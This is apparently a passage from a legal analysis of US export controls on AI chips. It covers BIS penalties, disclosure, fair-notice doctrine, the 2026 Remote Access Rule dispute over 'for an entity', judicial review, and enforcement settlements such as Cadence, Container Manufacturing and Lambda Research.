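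The limits also apply per violation. If the distributor wrote on its export filing that the Malaysian sale needed no license and gave the wrong control number, it made two false statements in addition to the illegal shipment. With three violations at $20 million each, the theoretical maximum in a contested case could be $60 million. In its settlement guidance, BIS says it generally does not charge several violations for a single export and treats linked clerical errors as related. But a company that fights the charges instead of settling can face more of them and a higher fine.

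### Reporting a violation to BIS

To qualify for the lower base penalty, a company must disclose the violation to BIS before any government agency has both learned of it from someone else and opened an inquiry. Senior management must have authorized the disclosure. For a significant violation, the company sends a short first notice and then has 180 days to deliver a full account. It can report minor violations in an abbreviated form and submit those reports in quarterly batches.

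Disclosure lowers the distributor's starting penalty by up to $5 million in an ordinary case and up to $10 million in an egregious one. It does not guarantee leniency, since other factors can outweigh it and BIS may still refer the case to prosecutors.

Since 2024 BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. This applies only if the company has found the violation, so a company could avoid it by never auditing its sales. But it would then forgo the penalty reduction for disclosure, and BIS could treat the missing audits as a sign of a poor compliance program or even recklessness.

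The guidance is less clear on whether a failure to disclose can make a case egregious. BIS gives "substantial weight" to four factors and calls the fourth "Factor D ('individual characteristics')". In the current text, Factor D is the failure to disclose, and individual characteristics are Factor E. BIS apparently added the disclosure factor without updating the reference.

### When failing to check is itself a violation

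The EAR has no general provision that makes it illegal to research a customer badly. Some specific duties come close to doing so, and for most of them BIS does not have to prove what the company knew.

Paragraph (g)(2) contains the clearest negligence standard. A company that has made a statement to BIS must correct it as soon as it receives information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed or may change. Suppose the exporter that listed three remote users in its license application later receives an email from the data center listing four. If nobody opens the email, the exporter may not "know" about the fourth user, but it has received the information, and BIS can argue that a prudent exporter would have read it. The duty applies only to a company that has made a statement to BIS, so it matters more for licensed sales than for the sale to Osaka.

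Reporting rules can also turn a diligence step into a binding duty. If a chip factory skips the quarterly vetting form for an "authorized" designer, it breaches paragraph (i), even if the designer is honest. If it carelessly gives a wrong answer on the form, BIS can use paragraph (g)(1), which has no express knowledge requirement. The same applies to the monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centers in Malaysia.

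If the distributor forgot to give the Osaka operator the notice that the Remote Access Rule requires, it broke a binding rule, even though BIS may not be able to prove that the distributor knew about the Beijing customer. License conditions, such as the laboratory certificate for H200-class chips, work similarly.

Companies must also keep the records the EAR require, and losing them is a violation regardless of fault. BIS treats an accidental loss, for example in a flood, as minor. These rules require a company to preserve what it has, but not to make inquiries that no other rule requires, so a distributor that never questioned the Osaka operator would have no answers to keep.

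Companies also have no general duty to report other people's violations. A company that discovers a customer's violation "may notify" BIS, and BIS states that such notice is not one of the reporting requirements that paragraph (i) refers to. But the company must stop dealing in the items concerned, because it now has knowledge of the violation.

### Can private plaintiffs sue?

Section 4819 lets the Secretary of Commerce impose civil penalties but does not give private parties a right to sue. Its clause preserving "other administrative or judicial remedies" does not create a new one. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have been unwilling to find a private right to sue that Congress did not intend to create.

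An injured person could instead sue for negligence under state law. Ukrainian civilians brought such suits in Texas in December 2025 against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser, alleging that the companies sold chips carelessly and so let them reach Russian missiles and drones. Plaintiffs have to show that the seller owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their injury.

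BIS's list of red flags is only guidance, but a plaintiff can offer it as evidence of what a reasonable seller would have noticed, which could help prove that the seller breached its duty of care. In many states, violating a safety law can establish breach by itself, but only if lawmakers meant the law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Sellers will reply that export controls serve national security and foreign policy, not the safety of particular individuals.

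Causation is a bigger obstacle, especially for AI chips. Investigators can recover a part with a serial number from a missile, but if a foreign army uses an AI model to choose targets, a victim would have to link the attack to that model and the model to a particular distributor's servers, which may have been a few dozen among thousands. The seller will also argue that the choices the smuggler and the army made after the sale break the chain of causation.

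Shareholders who sue a company for lying about its export compliance must usually prove that it intended to deceive or, in most courts, that it was reckless. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough for liability under the main securities-fraud provision.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. The Delaware decisions in *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) require them to show bad faith, for instance that the board made no attempt to set up a system for monitoring compliance or consciously ignored warnings. Directors would not normally be liable for approving a mediocre screening program, but they would be at serious risk of liability if they read a red-flag letter from BIS about a major customer and let the sales continue without asking questions.

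## How vague can a duty be and still bind?

American courts cancel an agency's fine if a reasonable company could not have learned from the regulations and the agency's public statements that its conduct was illegal. This rule, called "fair notice", doesn't require precise wording, so BIS can bind companies to a duty as loose as obtaining "sufficient information". Disputes will usually be about how much a particular company should have understood from such words.

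### Five ways to write a duty

| Method | Example | What the company knows in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | "Sufficient information" about a data center's customer checks | That it has to ask, but not how much is enough | BIS and the company can disagree about the same file |
| List of red flags | BIS's guidance for chip sellers of May 2025 | Which facts BIS finds suspicious | The list gives no weights, and a front company can avoid the listed signs |
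| Numerical threshold | 12 million TPP | Exactly where the line is | A buyer can stop just below it |
| Presumption | BIS treats a foundry's 16-nanometer chip as a data-center chip | What follows if it does nothing | It covers many innocent cases |
| Required certificate | A laboratory's test results for H200-class chips | Which document it needs, and when | The certificate is only as good as the signer's information |

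BIS usually combines these methods. In section 744.24 it set an exact threshold, but a seller needs "sufficient information" to determine whether a data center is above or below it. The seller can calculate that 757 H100 chips come to 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit, but not how many contracts, ownership charts and audits it needs to show that the data center rents Chinese companies 757 chips and not 758.

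In the summary of the Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demanded "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries. Note 3 to section 744.24, which is part of the regulation, uses the weaker word "sufficient." BIS could hardly charge a seller who had sufficient information just because its diligence was not robust. But an official judging a file with little information in it may still take the summary as a reason to find it insufficient.

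Even an exact threshold leaves a company uncertain if the company has to find out for itself whether the threshold is met. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any firm in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. If one listed company holds 30 percent of a Singapore firm and another holds 25 percent, the restrictions apply to that firm. Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* points out that exporters are strictly liable under this rule. An exporter that searches carefully but misses the 25 percent stake has still broken the rule. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters can't comply without tracing a foreign customer's ownership all the way up. The rule has been suspended for most of the time since it was issued, and BIS's *Extension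 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027.

BIS sometimes makes a text less precise on purpose. Its penalty guidelines used to give percentage ranges for how much certain mitigating factors could reduce a penalty. BIS deleted the ranges in 2024. According to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies Of Critical Importance*, it did so because it thought the ranges had confused companies about how large a reduction they were entitled to.

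### The case for an open standard

The main argument for an open standard is that a dishonest buyer can't plan around it. Nvidia's response to the first chip controls shows how quickly a company can adapt to an exact limit. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia made a version of its A100 for China, the A800, with a rate of 400. This was legal, and BIS rewrote the thresholds a year later. Smugglers can exploit exact limits too. If BIS announced that a lease, a power contract and an ownership chart were always enough to satisfy the duty, front companies would soon obtain all three.

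With an open standard, the agency also doesn't have to predict every method of evasion. In 2002, the Treasury Department explained how it would decide whether an exporter had reason to know that goods were going to Iran. It listed some criteria, including the parties' course of dealing and general knowledge of the industry, but said the others were "far too numerous to enumerate".

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule is worth the effort of writing when many people will often face the same situation, because the government can then do the analysis once for everyone. Chip sales only partly fit this description. Thousands of sales raise the same questions about ownership and delivery, but the schemes BIS most wants to stop are the unusual ones.

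### The case against

Much of the cost of a vague standard falls on careful sellers. Suppose the distributor in Texas would earn $500,000 on a lawful $10 million sale to a data center, but its lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance that BIS would later call the customer information insufficient and impose the maximum fine of $20 million.

Expected fine = 0.05 × $20,000,000 = $1,000,000

The distributor turns down a legal sale. If BIS had stated which documents were enough, the risk would be close to zero and the sale would go ahead. A seller that never expects an investigation has no reason to make this calculation. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) makes a similar point, that when companies can't tell what the law requires, some take too many precautions and others take too few because they may escape punishment anyway.

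A vague duty also gives officials more freedom to choose whom to punish. Suppose two sellers each hold the same kind of anonymous table of a data center's customers. BIS could accept the first seller's table and charge the second seller, perhaps because Congress was demanding a case, and the second seller could not cite anything in the regulations that settled whether the table was enough. Outsiders would find this unequal treatment hard to prove because the public seldom sees the files that BIS accepted.

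For ordinary sales, the case against vagueness seems stronger. BIS could list the minimum documents that are normally enough and keep the open standard for sellers who know something those documents don't explain. Its abandoned 2004 safe harbor would have worked roughly like this. Front companies could prepare the listed documents, but some already forge documents under the vague standard, and honest sellers would at least know when they had checked enough.

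### What counts as fair notice

In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit cancelled a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric over the way it distilled a solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals. The court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation, but found that neither the text nor the agency's statements had made that reading clear in advance. A company can therefore avoid a fine for past conduct if it had no clear notice of what a rule required, even when the court accepts the agency's reading.

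Businesses get less protection from vague rules than criminal defendants do. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that companies can study economic regulations beforehand and may be able to ask the regulator to clarify them. It added that a requirement of knowledge makes a vague law less unfair. This reasoning helps BIS, because exporters can ask it for an advisory opinion and section 744.24 applies only to those with "knowledge". However, the presumption in Note 3 weakens the protection that the knowledge requirement gives exporters.

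A challenge to the phrase "sufficient information" itself would therefore probably fail. A seller that shipped after the data center refused to answer any questions could hardly claim not to know how much information was enough. The argument would be much stronger for a seller that had obtained an audited but anonymous customer table, because it couldn't have learned from Note 3 that BIS requires names.

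Two economic sanctions cases show how courts treat a loose standard and a surprising interpretation. The Treasury Department enforces sanctions, but it faces much the same problem as BIS because goods and services reach forbidden parties through companies that are not themselves off limits.

**Epsilon Electronics.** Epsilon, a California company that sold car stereos, made 39 shipments to a distributor in Dubai between 2008 and 2012. Treasury fined it about $4 million for supplying Iran, without proving that the stereos had arrived there. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that Treasury only had to show that Epsilon had reason to know that the goods were intended specifically for Iran. Treasury could infer this from evidence that the distributor sold its goods there.

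The court upheld the finding of liability for the first 34 shipments but not for the last five. Epsilon had exchanged emails with the distributor about selling in Dubai before those five shipments, and Treasury had not adequately explained why it gave the emails so little weight. The court sent the case back, and Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million.

The decision dealt more with the meaning of "reason to know" and Treasury's evidence than with notice. But the court was willing to enforce this open-ended standard even though Treasury had published only general guidance on it. BIS could use the court's reasoning to argue that a seller who knows a data center serves almost only Chinese companies also knows what the next shipment is for.

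*Epsilon* would help BIS less if the seller had never looked into the data center's business. The EAR's definition of knowledge is best read as requiring awareness, so a revealing website proves little about an exporter who never visited it. Sellers will cite the ruling on the last five shipments to argue that BIS must explain why it rejects a file of reassuring answers. But that ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, and Congress has exempted export controls from much of that law.

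In May 2014, Exxon Mobil subsidiaries signed eight documents with the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Rosneft's president, Igor Sechin, signed for Rosneft. The United States had sanctioned him a few weeks earlier, but Exxon could still do business with Rosneft. Treasury fined Exxon $2 million on the theory that Sechin had provided Exxon with a service by signing.

Exxon pointed to statements by White House and Treasury officials that the sanctions were aimed at Sechin's personal assets, not at the company he managed. Treasury relied on website guidance about its Burma sanctions, where it had warned against contracts signed by a sanctioned official. In *Exxon Mobil v. Mnuchin* (2019), a federal trial court in Texas cancelled the fine. The court found that the text of the Russian sanctions did not clearly cover Sechin's signature and that the Burma guidance had not given Exxon fair notice.

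Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and BIS may argue that Exxon's facts were unusual. But the principle behind the case is older and broader, as *General Electric* shows. It applies especially strongly when an agency punishes a company for doing something that officials had publicly suggested was allowed.

### "For an entity"

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raises this problem for past sales. Since BIS revised the chip controls on November 17, 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips that a seller knows are destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies took this to mean an entity that buys or receives the chips, not one that rents them remotely.

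BIS states in its introduction to the Remote Access Rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to recipients of that kind. BIS reads the phrase as also covering chips that a restricted company purchases "directly or indirectly" through someone else, and a data center's chips if such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises anyone who has violated the requirement under this reading to disclose it.

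Under BIS's 50 percent test, whether the seller needs a license depends on the customer's share of the data center's chips, not on how much computing power the customer gets. Suppose a small data center in Japan bought 200 H100 chips in 2024 to rent 120 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The customer's share is 60 percent, so the seller needed a license if it knew of the plan, although 120 chips total only 1.9 million TPP. If the data center had instead bought 10,000 chips and rented 4,000 to the same customer, the share would have been 40 percent. The test would not have required a license, even though the customer would have had more than 63 million TPP.

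BIS can make a respectable argument from the wording. "For" often means "on behalf of" or "for the benefit of", and a data center that a supplier equips for a single Chinese tenant is, in ordinary English, a data center for that tenant. The May 2025 guidance also made it a red flag if a cloud provider did not affirm that it had no users headquartered in China, so sellers knew that such users worried BIS.

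The history suggests the opposite. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026, the controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not go without a license. When BIS introduced the phrase "for an entity" in 2023, it also asked the public how it might address Chinese companies' use of cloud providers, which it would have had less reason to do if it had just prohibited much of that use.

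BIS's policy statement of May 2025 is even harder to reconcile with its reading. There, BIS told sellers to seek a license for chips used to train Chinese companies' models only if they knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. If every chip destined mainly for a Chinese user already needed a license, that condition would have mattered only for data centers with a smaller share of Chinese use, but BIS did not draw that distinction.

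BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, the House-passed bill on licenses for remote access. WilmerHale says BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute, and notes that the outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

The 2009 advice helps exporters less than it first appears, because it concerned renting out computing power, in which the provider sends nothing to the user, while Section 744.23 concerns the earlier shipment of chips to the data center. BIS can say without contradicting itself that the rental is not an export but selling chips for it is. BIS's support for the bill is also ambiguous, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

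The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own documents from November still read as if it were changing the law. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on shipments, in response to technological change. BIS also gave data centers that already serve restricted companies 90 days to get a license, which is odd treatment for a practice that may have involved illegal shipments since 2023. Jones Day describes the new rule as closing a gap. The National Law Review treats the prohibition as retroactive and mocks the claim that it was there all along.

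The data center near Osaka that served only Tencent would be a good test. Its owner, Datasection, has said that the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. If that approval was a license, it is consistent with section 744.23 covering such arrangements. But if officials told the company that it didn't need a license, BIS would find it very hard to argue that the section had obviously covered them.

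On balance, BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but its claim that companies should have known it is weak. The 50 percent figure comes from BIS's introduction, and nobody could have derived it from those three words. A seller that supplied the small Japanese data center in 2024 would have a stronger notice defense than Exxon did, because the agency accusing it is the same one that gave the reassuring advice. The defense is much weaker for a seller that knew a Chinese company was paying for the chips through an intermediary, because "for" naturally covers the person who pays, and nothing in the advice on cloud computing contradicted that.

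For shipments after November 19, 2026, companies have notice of what BIS thinks. They can still argue that it is wrong.

Companies now have to decide what to do about earlier sales. The general time limit for civil fines is five years, so BIS has until December 2028 to pursue a sale made in December 2023. Disclosure would lower the starting penalty, and deliberate silence could raise the fine. A company that honestly believes BIS is wrong can answer that it has no violation to disclose. It could also report the facts while denying that they amount to a violation, but that would give BIS the evidence.

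If BIS is right about section 744.23, a data center operator that knows how its chips were bought might breach General Prohibition 10 by keeping them running. That prohibition bans dealing in items connected with a known violation.

### The license requirement that BIS moved

The other dispute began when BIS moved a license requirement from one section of its regulations to another. Since 2023, sellers had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the companies were located. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6 and made it part of a worldwide requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters then asked whether BIS was still enforcing the earlier headquarters-based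 requirement for those chips.

On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The promise of non-enforcement covered chips "only to the extent" that they were not for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries.

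Officials apparently disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an anonymous memo of May 29, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which claimed that the administration had left Chinese companies free to obtain the best chips. Citing Bloomberg, it also reports that administration officials argued for a week over whether the policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. This account is secondhand, and the article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, although only about a year separates the announcement from the guidance. Still, if officials at the center of the policy were unsure what it allowed, an exporter could reasonably have been unsure too.

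BIS has the better argument about the text. A press release can't repeal a regulation, and the license requirement stayed in section 742.6 throughout. An exporter that sold servers to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company in November 2025 could have read it there. The dispute over "for an entity" was different because the text itself was unclear.

The exporter's best defense is that BIS misled it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court held that the company should have had a chance to show that the responsible agency's own regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one. That was a criminal case, and the exporter would have to show that it relied on the May 2025 announcement and that its reliance was reasonable. An email from that summer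 asking BIS whether the older requirement still applied would show that the exporter took care, but also that it knew the requirement was in doubt before it shipped.

The move may also have changed how much fault BIS has to prove. Section 744.23 applies only to exporters with knowledge, whereas section 742.6 contains destination controls. A seller that never discovered the Shenzhen parent might have escaped liability under the old version but could be strictly liable under the new one. BIS did not describe the move as changing the fault standard, which gives the seller an argument for leniency.

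In the same guidance, BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". An operator must also be "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR", so the guidance does little to reassure one that is unsure whether its activities are consistent with the EAR. Still, a vague promise should be easy to invoke, unlike a vague duty, because a court would be reluctant to let BIS punish an honest operator for relying on the promise's plain meaning.

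### Can anyone take BIS to court?

Congress has made it hard to challenge export rules directly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the final version in court as reasonable. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the comment procedure and the usual court review. BIS cited this exemption when it extended the suspension of its ownership rule without asking for comments. BIS can also act quickly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that two chip rules took effect on December 2, 2024, three days before the Federal Register printed them, though BIS delayed compliance for certain items until the end of that month.

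A chip seller therefore can't ask a judge to strike down section 744.24 as unreasonable. It can argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers, as FedEx did without success, or that the rule violates the Constitution. It can also wait until BIS charges it and raise its objections then, but that means risking a violation. It is less settled how closely a court would review a contested fine, because the exemption is broad but the Act also guarantees a formal hearing before BIS can impose a fine.

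BIS may have more power over remote access than the fate of the Remote Access Security Act suggests. The 2018 Act gives BIS power over in-country transfers, and a data center that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company has arguably changed both their end use and their end user.

BIS's power is least certain over data centers that were already serving such companies when the rule took effect. They need a license to continue after February 17, 2027, but they aren't shipping anything, and their customers and uses may not have changed. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. If there isn't one, BIS's only clear power is to restrict what these data centers receive in the future.

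### How much weight do BIS's readings carry?

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A court would therefore interpret "in-country transfer" in the 2018 Act without deferring to BIS, though it might find BIS's view persuasive.

The dispute over "for an entity" concerns a regulation that BIS wrote itself, so *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) applies rather than *Loper Bright*, which did not overrule it. Under *Kisor*, a court may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is still ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment, and it may not take companies by unfair surprise.

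BIS's reading would have difficulty meeting the last condition. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department interpretation that would have made drug companies liable for years of overtime. The department had for decades raised no objection to how the companies paid their sales staff. Chip sellers would likewise contrast BIS's reading with its earlier advice on cloud computing. They could also question BIS's expertise, since BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

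Without deference, BIS could still win if the judge independently found its reading the best one. Some judges are cautious in national security cases, and BIS would stress that Congress wanted to keep this technology from China. Even if the court accepted BIS's reading, the seller could cite *General Electric* and ask it to cancel the fine because the seller lacked fair notice. In a criminal case, the government would also have to prove willfulness, which is nearly impossible if the seller honestly relied on BIS's published advice.

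### Fines without a jury

BIS decides its civil cases in-house, through an administrative law judge and the Under Secretary. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house process to seek a $300,000 penalty from a hedge-fund manager for securities fraud. The claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish, so the Constitution entitled him to a jury trial in federal court.

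The Court left an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency, and it has long treated parts of immigration, customs and foreign trade this way. Export licensing seems to fit the exception, because shipping goods without a license under a modern control list has no obvious counterpart in the suits that ordinary courts heard in the 18th century. BIS is in a weaker position when it accuses a company of lying on a license application, because that charge looks much more like fraud.

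Appeals courts have not always accepted such a broad label. In *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the department could not penalize a New Jersey farm in its own in-house proceedings for its treatment of seasonal workers from abroad. The government had relied on its power over immigration, but the court thought the claims resembled a contract dispute. A chip seller could similarly argue that its case is about ordinary business conduct, but this is harder to argue for export controls because the forbidden act is itself a movement of goods in foreign trade.

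The best-known later dispute concerned fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed on phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. In 2025, one appeals court cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine under *Jarkesy*, while two others upheld fines against its competitors. Those two courts reasoned that a phone company can refuse to pay, and the government must then sue and give the company a jury trial. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. Its ruling won't necessarily settle the question for BIS, because the 2018 Act doesn't expressly promise exporters that kind of jury trial and the FCC's fines didn't involve foreign trade.

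A right to a jury would matter most to a company with a sympathetic story, such as a seller that relied on the cloud advice and then faced a fine of twice the value of its sales. It would also make cases slower and more expensive for BIS, which might settle more of them for less. But *Jarkesy* was about fines, so a jury would probably have no say if BIS refused a license, put a foreign data center on the Entity List or sought a ban on exporting. Those measures could do more harm than a fine to a company whose whole business depends on American chips.

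## What conduct has been punished so far?

BIS does not appear to have fined any seller of AI chips for careless checking alone. Its main settlements since 2023 concern other products, from hard drives to spare parts for can-making machines, and nearly every charge in them is for either an unlicensed shipment or an act done with knowledge of a violation. In its AI chip cases, the Justice Department accuses the defendants of smuggling, not of careless checks on their customers.

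The settlements still show how BIS uses facts about a company's checks to support charges. They are weaker evidence of what the law means, because a company that settles can negotiate the charges and no judge reviews BIS's interpretation.

### The main BIS settlements

The table draws on BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the press releases in BIS's *News and Updates*, and individual orders. No case in the table concerns AI chips. "None" in the fourth column means that BIS charged the company only with unlicensed shipments, which did not require BIS to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

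| Company and date | What it supplied, and to whom | Civil penalty | Knowledge charged | What was wrong with its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | None | It looked only at the last stage of manufacturing for American technology |
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company | $500,000 | None | It blamed a data-entry error |
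| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, June 2025 | Power-control chips to Huawei | $4.25 million | In 11 of 15 charges | Its Chinese facility passed product samples on without a license |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95.3 million | In 57 of 61 charges | Staff sold to the university under an alias |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chipmaking machines to the Chinese foundry SMIC | $252.5 million | None, though BIS cited signs of evasion | It relied on a legal test that isn't in the EAR |
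| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and car software to Huawei | $36.2 million | None | It trusted wrong internal advice despite suppliers' warnings |
| Container Manufacturing, August 2026 | Machine parts to a factory in Russia | $1 million | In 2 of 10 charges | It screened the customer but shipped parts that needed a license |
| Lambda Research, October 2026 | Optical-design software to Huawei and another listed company | $2 million, suspended | In 11 of 66 charges | It relied on news reports and had no compliance procedures |

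In most of these cases the seller knew who its customer was but misread or ignored the rules. An AI chip seller, by contrast, often knows the rules but cannot tell who is behind a trading company in Lisbon. These cases therefore show little about how hard a seller has to look for a hidden customer.

The closest example is Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List, bought from Cadence under the name Central South CAD Center. According to BIS, Cadence had reason to know that the center and the university were closely linked, because they shared staff and Cadence's equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence eventually froze sales to the center because of the link, but then agreed to assign the contracts to Phytium, another company with ties to the university.

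Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology, so BIS did not have to argue that Cadence should have researched its customer better. BIS reported 56 violations in its press release but 61 charges in its annual report. It suspended half of the penalty until Cadence paid what it owed in a parallel criminal case, including $45 million in forfeitures.

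### Container Manufacturing and the bank's warning

Container Manufacturing is a nine-person company in Ohio that supplies machines for making the tops of drink cans. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company's American-owned customer in Russia sold the factory there to a Russian buyer. That September, Container Manufacturing began checking the new owner against the government's Consolidated Screening List. BIS accepts in its *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026) that the company never found a match.

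Screening the customer's name could not have shown that a license was needed, because the requirement depended on the goods and the country. On February 24, 2023, BIS added two of the relevant customs codes to its list of industrial goods that need a license for Russia. Twenty-seven days later, Container Manufacturing shipped parts under those codes without a license. By December 2024 it had made seven more unlicensed shipments, four of them through a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. It knew the parts were going to the Russian factory.

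In December 2024 Container Manufacturing's bank refused to process two payments for the parts. The company told the customer that the bank had cited "the embargo on Russia". It contacted the bank and asked outside lawyers about the license, but did not stop the sales while it waited for a clear answer. In January it asked whether the customer would reissue its orders in the name of a partner.

A Turkish construction company then paid for the parts. Container Manufacturing's earlier shipping instructions had listed such intermediaries as resellers, but the new ones listed the Turkish company as the final recipient and a "direct consumer". The last two shipments left for Russia on March 2 and March 7, 2025.

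BIS charged only these two shipments under section 764.2(e), which covers acting with knowledge of a violation. The company knew the destination throughout. The change came in December 2024, when the bank told it that the law might forbid the sales. BIS's choice of charges suggests that paragraph (e) requires some awareness of the violation, not just knowledge of where the goods are going.

That inference has limits. The company had already taken legal advice about the Russian sales in April 2024, and BIS does not disclose what that advice was. BIS may also have dropped some knowledge charges to get a settlement.

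The order is also relevant to the dispute over whether "reason to know" is a negligence standard. BIS accused the company of acting with "knowledge or reason to know", but quoted the EAR's full definition of knowledge in a footnote, including awareness of a high probability. BIS relied on warnings the company had received, and did not argue that the company had reason to know whatever a more careful exporter would have discovered.

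BIS also listed two facts that it described as "unknown to Container Manufacturing." The customer's corporate group supplied aluminum slugs, which manufacturers can turn into military goods, and the group's leaders had close ties to officials who oversee Russia's defense industry. Better research might have uncovered both facts, but BIS brought no charge for the failure to find them.

| Fact | How BIS used it |
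|---|---|
| Eight shipments without a license, 2023–2024 | Eight charges of prohibited conduct |
| Two shipments after the bank's refusal, 2025 | Two charges of acting with knowledge |
| The bank's warning and the altered paperwork | Evidence of knowledge, not separate charges |
| Failure to learn of the customer's defense ties | No charge |
| Cooperation and a better compliance program | Factors in the company's favor |

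The $1 million fine was nearly four times the $264,721 value of the parts, and Export Law Blog's *Ohio Company Settles Charges for Exports of Can-Making Equipment to Russia* calls it "eye-watering". BIS names no factor in the order that raised the fine. Mondaq suggests that the two knowing violations may explain the amount. It also notes that the company apparently did not disclose the matter voluntarily; disclosure would have lowered the starting point for the fine.

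However, a fine of that proportion does not require knowledge. In January 2025 the toolmaker Haas Automation settled with BIS for $1.5 million over machine parts worth $29,254, about 51 times their value. BIS charged Haas with one prohibited act and 41 counts of causing or aiding violations, but did not charge it with acting knowingly. For small shipments, the possible fine depends more on the fixed maximum of $374,474 per violation than on the value of the goods. Container Manufacturing's ten violations exposed it to a maximum fine of at least $3.7 million.

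### Lambda Research and the automatic updates

Lambda Research sells software for designing lenses and lighting. Between 2021 and 2025, it supplied or serviced software for Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and for SiCarrier, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. The software was ordinary enough that Lambda could have sent it to most customers without a license. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) breaks down the 66 charges against Lambda.

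| Conduct | Charges | What BIS alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Sending Huawei Japan USB keys that unlock the software | 5 | Acting with knowledge of a violation |
| Selling Huawei Japan yearly maintenance and support | 6 | Acting with knowledge of a violation |
| Automatic updates to Huawei Japan | 47 | Unlicensed export |
| Automatic updates to SiCarrier | 7 | Unlicensed export |
| Supplying a university laboratory without a required statement | 1 | Missing document |

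More than four-fifths of the charges concern updates that Lambda's software sent out automatically. Lambda's mistake was to leave the updates running after BIS listed SiCarrier. SiCarrier had obtained the software before the listing, so the original transactions were not the problem. A company that sells AI servers and keeps updating their software could make the same mistake if it screens customers only at the time of sale.

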